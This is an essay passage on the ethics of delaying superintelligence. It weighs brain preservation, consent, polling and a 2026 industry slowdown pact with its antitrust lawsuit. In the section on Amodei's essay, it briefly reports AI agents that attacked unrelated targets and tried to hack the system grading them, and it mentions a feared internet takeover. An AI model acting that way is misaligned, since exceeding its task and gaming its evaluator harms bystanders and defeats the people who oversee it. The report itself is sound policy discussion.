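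In one method, a team pumps aldehydes (chemicals that lock proteins in place) through the blood vessels, adds an antifreeze and cools the brain for storage. Researchers have done this to animals under deep anaesthesia, and electron microscopes showed that the brains had kept their fine structure. Nobody has yet revived a preserved person.

Zeleznikow-Johnston starts from the view that long-term memories and personality depend mainly on how neurons are connected, and that these connections outlast the brain's activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the electrical activity in their brains stops, and the patients wake up with their memories. *Structural brain preservation* (2024), a review he wrote with Andrew McKenzie and others, adds the example of avalanche survivors whose brains went without blood flow for long periods.

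These cases show that memory can survive a pause, but they don't show that it can survive the much greater disruption of chemical fixation and decades in storage. In one experiment, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers froze and revived them. But the worm has about 300 neurons, while a person has about 86 billion. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the result. One of the paper's authors ran the experiment.

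Zeleznikow-Johnston proposes brain preservation as a way to weaken the case for developing AI quickly. People will accept an enormous risk from AI if they are otherwise certain to die, but a smaller one if preservation gives them another chance of living. He suspects that AI executives, who are mostly middle-aged, care more about money and power than about dying soon. But they can publicly justify speed by saying that "people are dying," and he wants to make that reason less persuasive. He also finds it odd to expect that superintelligence will master biology but be unable to restore a well-preserved brain.

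### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

He cites two surveys that he ran with McKenzie and Emil Kendziorra. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports the views of 312 neuroscientists, including 33 recruited as specialists in how brains store memories. Asked how likely it was that a successfully preserved brain would hold enough information for someone, in theory, to decode at least some long-term memories, they gave a median answer of 41%. But the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents may have held a view near the median.

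Decoding a few memories would not bring anybody back, so the researchers also asked how likely it was that someone could in theory use a preserved brain to build a computer emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40%, rising to 62% if scientists had also recorded the activity of the brain's cells before preserving it.

Only about 7% of the general neuroscientists contacted responded, and 12% of the memory specialists. On the decoding question, the specialists' median estimate was 30%, against 50% for the others, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be chance. The question also assumed ideal preservation, but outside a laboratory, brain tissue usually starts to deteriorate before preservation can begin.

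The second survey, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), asked 334 American doctors in October 2025 to imagine an elderly patient whom a team had preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies showed that the brain was intact down to the connections between neurons. The median estimate was a 25.5% chance that much of the information behind the patient's memory and personality remained, so that revival might be possible in the distant future. Asked a more general question, 47% of the doctors found future revival implausible and 28% found it plausible.

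Zeleznikow-Johnston summarises this as a 25% chance that such a patient "could ever potentially be revived". The doctors were estimating whether revival could be possible, not whether it will happen. For it to happen, someone also has to invent the technology, the organisation storing the brain has to last, and people in the future have to want to revive the patient. McKenzie argues in *How likely is brain preservation to work?* that these conditions depend heavily on one another, since all of them become likelier if the basic premise is sound. That is reasonable for the technology, but a storage company could go bankrupt even if the premise is sound. The median neuroscientist expected the first emulation of a human brain around 2125, so a company might have to stay in business for about a century.

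None of the people surveyed had a successful revival to learn from, and Kendziorra works for a foundation that promotes biostasis. The surveys are good evidence that many experts don't regard preservation as absurd, but weak evidence for any particular probability.

### How much longer people should wait

Bostrom's timing formula gives a rough test of whether preservation would weaken the case for haste. The formula multiplies the value of a successful launch by the chance of surviving until then, e^(−m₀t). If everyone who dies in the meantime is preserved, and each has a chance q of revival after a successful launch, that term becomes

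e^(−m₀t) + q(1 − e^(−m₀t)).

In the example with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year and a 0.75% death rate, the best wait is 11.4 years. If everyone accepts preservation, a 25% chance of revival lengthens it to about 14.6 years, and a 50% chance lengthens it to about 19. If only one person in ten accepts, a 25% chance of revival lengthens the wait by about three months.

The effect on the woman with the nerve disease is also small. A 25% chance of revival lowers the highest risk at which she should want an immediate launch from about 76% to about 70%, because she would still have a 75% chance of never being revived. Zeleznikow-Johnston is right about the direction of the effect, but preservation would change the argument much only if the odds of revival were far better and nearly everyone accepted the offer.

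Still, people persuaded by Bostrom's simplest calculation have little excuse for ignoring preservation, which endangers nobody else. A reader of Bostrom's paper pointed out that the arithmetic favouring a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone equally favours preservation with a 97% chance of failure.

### Bostrom's and Barnett's replies

Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would make it worthwhile to wait longer for superintelligence. He thinks there is a decent chance that the technology has been good enough for decades, "yet uptake remains negligible". Organisations have preserved only several hundred people worldwide. He also sees why people might not want to leave their social lives and return much later. He thinks more people would accept medicine that slowed ageing, though progress has been slow and expensive treatments might reach too few people to matter globally.

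Another reader doubted that society could maintain cryonics for many decades without a catastrophe interrupting it. This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes a long delay because the world is badly governed, since that same world would have to look after the preserved brains.

In a discussion of Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Matthew Barnett rejected cryonics as a substitute for faster AI because he cares about nearly everyone on Earth and couldn't persuade them all to sign up. He also thinks a cure for ageing would be far better than preservation, since people would still have to grow old, fall ill and die before being preserved. He would support both cryonics and faster AI.

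His first objection is weaker against a government than against a private campaign. A government could pay for preservation and make it a routine part of hospital care, though it couldn't make people want it. His second objection is stronger, because even a successful revival would not undo the years of illness that a cure might have prevented.

One of Barnett's opponents also thought cryonics made little difference to the choice between speed and delay, though very cheap cryonics might save lives at about a twentieth of the present cost. They disagreed mainly about safety. The opponent thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk from AI, while Barnett doubted that even a long delay would reduce it much. Someone who agrees with Barnett about that has little reason to accept a delay, even if preservation works.

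### Turning a hedge into compensation

Zeleznikow-Johnston calls brain preservation a hedge, and thinks a tiny fraction of the money that investors put into Anthropic and OpenAI would be enough to develop it. He doesn't claim that anyone owes it to people who die waiting, but a hedge can be worth having even if nobody has wronged anyone.

For brain preservation to count as compensation, the people whom the delay protects would have to pay for it. At present the customer pays, usually through life insurance. The people protected would also have to offer it to others, including those who voted against the delay, because those others had lost something through the delay. And the offer would have to be worth something to the person who receives it.

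Many people place no value on brain preservation. They may expect an afterlife, doubt that an emulation of their brain would be them, or not want to wake up in the twenty-second century. A government that offers them only preservation has offered them nothing they value.

Even people who want brain preservation could end up worse off for it. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, describes "trap situations", in which someone revives a person into a miserable life that she can't end. Future researchers might experiment on her, for example, or a company might keep her in a virtual world she finds unbearable. Story doesn't claim that this is likely, but he thinks it is possible enough that people who choose cryonics have something to lose. He adds that living in the distant future would probably change a person's goals so much that she can't now judge whether living then would be good for her.

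This makes preservation a poor replacement for a cure, though it doesn't make it wrong to offer it to someone who understands the gamble. A cure would give the woman with the nerve disease more years with her children while they are growing up. If she is revived in 2125, she may get a great many years, but she will have missed her children's childhood.

Offering preservation as compensation for delay also carries risks. Preservation would probably work best if a team began before the patient's heart stopped, which Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues believe no country allows. They asked the doctors about a patient who had chosen assisted dying and wanted the procedure to start once she was unconscious. About 44% thought this should be legal and 29% thought it shouldn't. If a government delayed a cure and then offered a benefit that worked best for people whose deaths were planned, some patients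 could feel pressure to die early. Officials might also worry less about prolonging a delay if they could tell themselves that its victims might be revived.

### A rough budget

Suppose the United States delays AI for two years and offers preservation to everyone who dies during that time. About 3.1 million Americans die each year, so the offer would cover about 6.2 million people. Story puts the price at $80,000 or more per person. If one person in twenty accepts, far more than choose it now, the government would pay for 310,000 preservations.

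People who decline brain preservation should arguably get something of equal value. Otherwise, the scheme compensates only those who share the unusual hope of being revived. The second row of the table shows the cost of letting everyone choose between preservation and $80,000 in cash.

| Offer during a two-year delay | People who receive something | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation only, if one in twenty accepts | 310,000 | $24.8 billion |
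| Preservation or $80,000 in cash | 6.2 million | $496 billion |

On the doctors' median estimate, about 79,000 of the 310,000 brains would keep enough information for revival to be possible, at around $314,000 each. Those 79,000 are one in 80 of the people who died, so the cheaper scheme would give nothing to nearly everyone who lost by the delay.

The more expensive scheme would cost about $1,460 per American over the two years, which is cheap if the delay achieves much. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million. At that rate, cutting someone's risk of dying by two percentage points is worth over $260,000. Nobody could pay that much for every such reduction, but a country that got even a small part of that reduction could afford $1,460 per person.

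Delivery is the harder problem, because 310,000 people is hundreds of times as many as anyone has preserved so far, and hospitals couldn't train the teams before a two-year delay was over. Doctors would also have to identify dying people in time for them to be paid, so someone who died of a sudden stroke would get neither the money nor the procedure.

### Medicine and money

More funding for research on ageing could eventually help almost everyone live longer, replacing the same kind of benefit that a delay takes away. But the research might take decades to produce a treatment. By then the woman with the nerve disease would be dead and the healthy 25-year-old would be middle-aged, so the money would mainly help people who lost little by the delay. Paying for more clinical trials would do more for people who are already ill, provided there are promising drugs to test.

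New drugs for the neglected diseases of poor countries would also take time to develop, but existing drugs are already available. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, although a six-month course of cheap medicine cures most cases. The World Health Organization reported that malaria programmes received about $4 billion in 2023, about $4.3 billion less than they needed. The $24.8 billion for preserving 310,000 Americans would cover a shortfall of that size for nearly six years.

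Spending the money on malaria would almost certainly save more lives than spending it on brain preservation. But if the American government owes something to a dying woman in Ohio, it can't compensate her by treating a child in Nigeria, because compensation goes to the person who bore the loss. The malaria spending could count towards what the government owes to Nigerians, since many of them also lose by the delay.

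Allowing narrower medical AI during a restriction could help patients soonest, and it would give some of them the kind of treatment they had been waiting for. But if the narrow systems are safe, allowing them doesn't compensate patients, because a government would have no good reason to ban them anyway. A government would be giving patients something extra if it bought computing power for medical researchers, or paid for hospitals to use tools they couldn't otherwise afford.

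Cash compensates people better for income lost to a delay than for lost years of life. If faster AI would have made a farmer in Malawi richer, cash can replace the income he lost, and it can reach him by phone within weeks. Roshni Sahoo, Paul Niehaus and colleagues estimated in 2025 that cash transfers could roughly end extreme poverty for about 0.3% of the world's income, or some $330 billion a year. This is about a third more than the $248 billion a year it would cost to offer dying Americans preservation or cash.

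Money can save lives as well. In a large trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave poor households about $1,000 each, and Michael Walker, Edward Miguel and colleagues reported in 2025 that infant deaths fell by nearly half. For a farmer already dying of cancer, though, the same $1,000 would be like Goodin's concert tickets. It might pay for pain relief or his children's schooling, and he might be grateful, but he could still say he would rather have had the cure.

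## The taxi driver at the bridge: whose consent is needed

Before deciding what to pay people for waiting, a government could ask whether they agree to wait. People who consent to a delay usually can't complain about it. Emma Pierson, for example, would rather risk cancer than see AI move so fast, so she can't say that a delay wronged her. But the debate about consent has mostly concerned the opposite decision, whether companies may build dangerous AI without permission from the people it might kill.

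In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines sitting in the back of a taxi with his two closest relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the annoyed driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström says no, as nearly anyone would.

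He compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. OpenAI released it the next day without a catastrophe, but a driver who lands safely on the far side has still gambled with his passengers' lives.

Häggström thinks three differences between the cases give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. First, nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. Second, more is at stake on both sides, since GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, and a catastrophe would kill eight billion people instead of four. Third, the driver asked his passengers, while Altman asked hardly anyone.

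The second difference supports his argument less clearly. Five minutes are worth almost nothing to the passengers in his story, but suppose one of them is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. If arriving five minutes sooner raises her chance of survival by ten percentage points, jumping saves about 0.1 lives on average and loses 0.04. Her relatives would probably tell the driver to jump. A stranger sharing the taxi might refuse, and the driver would then have to either risk the stranger's life without permission or reduce the woman's chance of survival.

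### Eight billion vetoes

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, which raises the question of consent because a surgeon has to ask the patient first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out, this requirement gives one person with no medical training a veto over the experts. But if 8.2 billion patients share a single operation, nobody can refuse it without refusing it for everyone else.

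Häggström takes this problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't work for engineering projects that affect large groups. Almost no project could go ahead if everyone had a veto, but Hansson thought it wrong to call a process without vetoes informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström adds that universal vetoes would have stopped the technological progress that made people rich.

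Hansson also objected that the people planning a large project, unlike a surgeon with a patient, often can't say precisely whom it will affect. He added that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when they should have been able to help work out the alternatives.

Häggström concludes that AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent." He thinks they would need it even if he knew that no catastrophe would follow, because their plans would transform work and the rest of society. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed. He found neither condition met in August 2025.

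His comparison with the first atomic bomb test suggests that AI executives must also ask the public. Physicists on the Manhattan Project investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and thought it very unlikely but couldn't quite rule it out. They couldn't have asked the public, because the bomb was secret. AI executives discuss the danger in interviews, so they can't give secrecy as a reason for not asking.

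In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström was more specific. He accepted that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thought it reasonable to require it from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

A majority would also have to know how much risk it was accepting in total. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Delays also add up, and voters who approve a one-year pause have not approved ten in a row.

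Using a developer's products doesn't amount to consenting to the risk of catastrophe, though a developer might argue that it does. A passenger doesn't agree to a jump by getting into a taxi. People who never use AI would also die in a catastrophe.

### Whether waiting needs consent too

If launching superintelligence needs consent, supporters of speed can ask whether delaying it also needs the consent of the people who will die waiting. Häggström doesn't address this, but his taxi example suggests that delay doesn't need their consent, because a driver who stops at an open bridge needs nobody's permission, even if a passenger is having a heart attack.

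One explanation is that people need consent to change the status quo but not to maintain it. This depends on what the status quo is. Häggström seems to have in mind a world without superintelligence. But the Future of Life Institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, and its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes "fast, unregulated development" as the status quo. On that description, a government would need consent to slow AI down, while companies could continue without it. Neither description is wrong, so we can't determine who needs consent by appealing to the status quo.

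A better explanation is that imposing a risk is different from withholding a benefit. A patient can refuse an operation, but she can't force a surgeon to perform one. The taxi driver owes his passengers a ride, but not a stunt. This explanation covers a company that pauses its own research. It only partly covers a government that stops companies willing to continue, because the government may be blocking a rescue in Hanser's sense.

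Suppose everyone in the taxi agrees to the jump, but a police officer blocks the road because the car might fall on the ship. Like the guard outside the dangerous operating theatre, he is protecting people who haven't agreed to the risk, so he doesn't need the passengers' consent. He does need authority to direct traffic, and a passer-by who parked a lorry across the road would have to show that he had such authority too.

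This suggests that both launching and delaying need a public mandate, even if neither needs everybody's agreement. Individuals couldn't have a veto over both, because superintelligence will either launch this year or not, and if every person could veto either outcome, neither would be permissible.

Majority consent leaves a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a "solid majority" means 60%, and 55% of people want to launch. Neither side has enough support, so there has to be a default. Häggström's rule makes waiting the default, and the best reason is that people can end a mistaken delay next year but can't undo a launch that has killed them. But a delay is also irreversible for the people who die during it. A fair compromise would require a larger majority for a launch and let an ordinary majority impose a short delay, which would end unless another vote renewed it.

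Supporters of a ban have sometimes asked for public consent only to lifting it. A 2025 statement signed by five Nobel laureates called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, released a poll with it, so supporters could say that the public had already accepted the ban. But they would probably want stronger evidence of consent than a poll from a company that wanted to launch a superintelligence.

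Votes on delay are also less fair than votes on launching. Everyone who votes for a launch shares the danger of extinction, but only about 2% of the world's adults will die during a two-year delay, and the others could easily outvote them. A patient who loses that vote has taken part in a democratic decision but hasn't agreed to wait.

### Who should have a vote

The usual argument for including patients in other countries is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. If a city plans to release sewage into a river, the principle gives people downstream a say even if they live in another country. The main alternative gives a say only to those who have to obey the decision. Only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, would then have a say in an American law slowing AI.

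Nozick thought that being affected by a decision was not enough to give someone a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. A patient hoping for AI medicine is in some ways like a rejected suitor when a company decides not to develop it, because she loses something that was never hers. The comparison doesn't fit the people a launch might kill, since their lives are already theirs. So Nozick's example supports asking the people at risk before launching, but not giving patients a vote on whether a company must build something.

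The principle is also circular, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007. Whom a decision affects depends on the options and which one the voters choose, so somebody must settle the options before anyone knows who should vote. Goodin thought the safest answer was to include everyone any possible decision might affect. That would give nearly the whole world a vote on most laws, which is absurd. It is much less absurd for superintelligence, which could kill or cure people everywhere.

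But nobody can hold such a vote. The V-Dem Institute, which studies democracy, estimates that about 72% of people live in autocracies. Even if everyone in every democracy agreed to a launch, they would make up well under half the world's population. People in autocracies would have to express their views through surveys or a special ballot, and many of their governments would not allow a free one. Häggström rejects universal consent partly because it would amount to a very long ban, but his own condition may therefore amount to one too. Supporters of a global delay can't meet the condition either.

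About 2.4 billion people are under 18. If they count as part of the world's population but can't vote, 60% of the population is about 85% of adults. Parents could vote on their children's behalf, as they consent to operations, but parents have their own reasons to want speed or delay. No single policy would serve both a healthy child, who usually gains from waiting, and a child with leukaemia, who may need the cure next year.

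Future people can't vote, and it isn't clear what their consent would mean. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) considers whether scientists may make genetic changes that later generations will inherit. He finds the debate over those generations' consent "mired in philosophical confusion" and concludes that informed consent gives no reason to restrict such changes. A decision about AI is even harder, since it will also affect who is born. Present voters can care about what happens to future people without pretending to have their permission. Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies on the interests of later generations but can't veto what those bodies decide, which is more honest than casting votes for people who don't exist.

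Another way to protect small groups is to give more votes to people with more at stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey have proposed. Suppose a delay would deprive the woman with the fatal nerve disease of a one-in-three chance of 40 more years of life. She would lose about 13 years on average, while a healthy 25-year-old would gain 1.2 years if the delay lowered the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. If votes were proportional to these stakes, she would get about 11 times as many as he would.

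Even if everyone who would die during a two-year delay had as much at stake as she does, together they would have less than a fifth of the votes. Weighted voting would make politicians take them more seriously, but it wouldn't let them stop a delay that most other people wanted. Officials would also have to decide how likely AI was to save each voter, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### What pollsters have asked

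Surveys are the best available evidence of how people might vote, and in the United States they mostly show support for slowing down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

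Fewer Americans want to stop AI development than slow it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, respondents chose between four policies for American AI companies, and 47% wanted the companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* poll that month also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances. So people who want to slow AI haven't necessarily overlooked its benefits.

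Opposition is stronger when pollsters ask about superintelligence. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% thought nobody should until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The institute is hardly neutral, but its survey described the technology and asked about its benefits as well as its risks.

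Support for slowing AI depends on the question asked. In September 2026, 68% of US voters backed a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). In October, just over half opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). The exact figures deserve little weight, but there was no majority of Americans in favour of going faster on any of these questions.

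If Bostrom's model describes what people want, older people should be keener on speed, but the limited evidence suggests the opposite. When researchers asked American adults in 2023 about a pause in AI research, about 51% supported it and 25% opposed it, and the oldest respondents were the most supportive. They may have cared more about their grandchildren than about a few extra years, not believed that AI would give them those years, or never considered that they could lose anything from a pause. Their answers don't show which explanation is right.

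Attitudes to AI often differ between countries. A 2025 poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. But in a 2024 poll by Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and people who like current AI products may not want superintelligence. Still, China has about four times as many people as the United States, so American opinion is a poor guide to what most of the world would accept.

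### The question about the people who wait

None of these pollsters appears to have asked how many deaths from disease people would accept in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. Quinnipiac came closest, finding that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 9% opposed it. But Quinnipiac didn't mention anyone who might lose by the slowdown, and someone could easily take the question to mean that companies would release their next chatbot a few months later.

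The Future of Life Institute asked people to rate reasons for developing advanced AI, and solving major social and scientific problems was among the most popular. It didn't ask whether they would still want a pause if that delayed the solutions. A researcher who worked on an Australian survey on AI risk later acknowledged that they didn't know whether the answers would have changed if the questions had stated what people would lose.

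Pollsters can ask whether people would support a policy despite its drawbacks. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a survey question on whether people's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Pollsters might similarly ask whether people would support a two-year pause that lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 3% if it also delayed a treatment for Alzheimer's by two years. They could vary the risk and the delay to find where support falls below half, and survey patients and their relatives separately. They would have to make clear that the figures for both risk and delay were guesses.

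The answers might also change as people learned more. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard about a book that warns of human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend, so they don't represent the public, but their answers show how far a single discussion can move people. Hearing from dying patients and about Amodei's medical forecasts might have moved them in the other direction.

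Even an ideal survey wouldn't establish consent. Consent is something a person does, as when a patient signs a form after a surgeon explains the operation. Telling a pollster that AI is developing too fast doesn't commit anyone to a particular delay, and 2,000 respondents can't agree to anything for millions of others. Surveys are better at showing that consent is missing. If only 5% of Americans want superhuman AI as quickly as possible, companies racing to build it can't plausibly claim that the public has approved. Supporters of restriction can claim more public sympathy, but that doesn't mean the people who would die waiting have agreed to the delay.

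Elections could turn opinion into a mandate, but they haven't done so yet. Ortutay and Sanders report that AI data centres featured prominently in major races before the American midterms of November 2026. But someone who votes against a data centre because of its noise or electricity use hasn't expressed a view on superintelligence. Neither party had broad trust on AI either. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither could be trusted to do a good job.

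A citizens' assembly could ask the question more carefully than a poll or an election. Its organisers choose ordinary people at random, give them time to question experts, and ask for their recommendations. Ireland used one with 99 citizens before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly on AI could consider Bostrom's figures alongside Carlsmith's. It could also address Hansson's complaint about finished proposals, since its members might suggest a delay with more clinical trials, or with exceptions for medical systems, instead of just voting for or against a pause.

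Such an assembly would need to seek out and hear from the people who would lose most from a delay. If organisers drew 100 adults at random worldwide, only about two would die during a two-year delay, and those two might not know they were ill. The Irish assembly listened to recorded interviews with women who had faced the decision. An assembly on AI could likewise hear from Pierson, and from patients desperate for an earlier cure.

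## The 2026 call to pace the frontier: companies slowing themselves

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. No electorate had voted on this and no law required it. The agreement began with an essay that Amodei published on 12 September, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed within a day.

According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei thought in January that a slowdown was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on while democracies held back. Two developments changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that had nothing to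 do with their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

### What Amodei asked for

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check its safety work and report incidents. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

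Amodei acknowledges the people who would gain from speed. He survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, and he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits. But he expects people to lose only modestly from pacing, since "progress will still seem fast". He also thinks researchers can now make good use of extra time. In 2023, when others first called for a pause, the models were so weak that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

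That is a good reason for slowing down now rather than earlier. But the extra "year or two" Amodei hopes for, which an average patient might find modest, is a large part of the time left to the woman with three years to live.

Anthropic's later steps, the six-week delay and 14-day wait of November, were much smaller. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve later ones. Doctors could use a released model during that wait, so it would affect patients mainly by delaying later models. If a cure needed ten more generations of models, waits of 14 days would postpone it by up to 140 days, and waits of 90 days by up to two and a half years. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models.

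Limiting the pace of AI also requires measuring it. Computing power is relatively easy to count, and California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. But better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power. A limit based on computing power alone could miss dangerous models and delay a harmless medical system that needed a lot of it. Testing what models can do would be fairer to patients, but it is harder than counting computing power.

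### Who agreed, and to what

Most early support was for the easiest part of the plan. Constantin reported that Altman promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". A company can give an evaluator a desk and a laptop without slowing down, so this does almost no harm to patients. Altman also welcomed federal safety standards but didn't think OpenAI needed to wait for them, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

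President Trump said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. He wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium and wanted technology companies to lead in making AI safer (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending they needed permission. He suspected they partly feared being sued if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. He said this kind of product liability should discipline AI companies, and that they shouldn't need official approval for their models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

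Sacks is right that any company can slow itself, but one that does so alone loses customers to its rivals, and they may build the dangerous system anyway. Two weeks later the White House brought the companies together to sign its voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Sacks treated it as the solution, but Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reported. The accord mentioned future "laws or regulations" only vaguely.

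### What one company owes

A company that slows only its own work doesn't stop anyone else from rescuing patients, so the decision by itself wrongs no patient, whatever its motive. Similarly, a baker who closes on Mondays doesn't owe her customers bread that day, whether she closes to rest, to save money or to avoid a lawsuit.

Amodei's forecasts of cures are not a promise to patients either. A customer who bought a year's subscription because the company advertised an upgrade has a stronger complaint than the patients do. If the upgrade never comes, the company should give that customer a partial refund.

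Most people also accept a duty to rescue someone when it is easy and safe. Suppose a company is holding back a finished model that could help design a treatment for the woman's nerve disease, because criminals might misuse it. If the company could safely let a few vetted medical researchers use the model, and nobody else had anything as good, it would be wrong to refuse just to save itself trouble. It would owe it to her to give the researchers access, but it wouldn't owe her money. The duty is much weaker when the company would have to spend billions of dollars training a dangerous model that doesn't exist yet.

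### When rivals slow down together

Competition law treats an agreement between rivals very differently from one company's decision. If one baker closes on Mondays, her customers can go to another. If all the bakers in town agree to close on Mondays, the customers may be able to sue because, though no baker owes them bread, they have a right to have the bakers decide separately.

Four American consumers made this kind of claim on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. They alleged that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly, and asked for triple damages and an order to stop (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint rests almost entirely on public statements, through which they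 say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. Amodei had written that rivals would need a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss some safety matters. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The evidence of an agreement may be too thin. Two executives who say that AI should slow down haven't necessarily agreed on how much to slow it, and Altman was soon arguing that the benefits justified accepting some risks. But the legal theory still matters for the compensation claim, because it shows that the law can make companies pay for withholding an improvement that none of them had to provide.

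The law would not compensate the people who lose most from a slowdown, though. Customers can recover damages only for injury to their "business or property", such as overpaying for a subscription. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less for six months, a subscriber could claim $12, which the court would triple to $36. The family of a patient who died waiting for a cure could claim nothing for her death.

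A dispute about smog had a similar result. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back devices that reduced exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled, and farmers also sued them over crops damaged by smog. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), a federal appeals court denied the farmers damages because their losses were outside the market in which the carmakers had allegedly stopped competing.

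AI companies could answer that their agreement protects people, whereas the carmakers' agreement exposed them to smog. That would probably not be enough in an American court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of defence and said that anyone who wanted an exception for an industry should ask Congress. The plaintiffs in the AI case take a similar position. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't accuse the companies of inventing the danger or object to them asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

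Amodei asked governments to let competitors hold certain safety discussions without breaking the law, a narrower request than permission to fix the pace of AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) still calls the industry's request a ruse. Constantin points out that the companies would have nobody to ask in Europe, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

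We have good reason to be suspicious when rivals conclude that they should compete less, because a slowdown preserves the leader's position and saves every company the cost of racing. But if the danger is real, an agreement may be the only kind of self-restraint that achieves much. It would make everyone safer because all the companies would slow down together, which is also why the patient would lose her alternative supplier.

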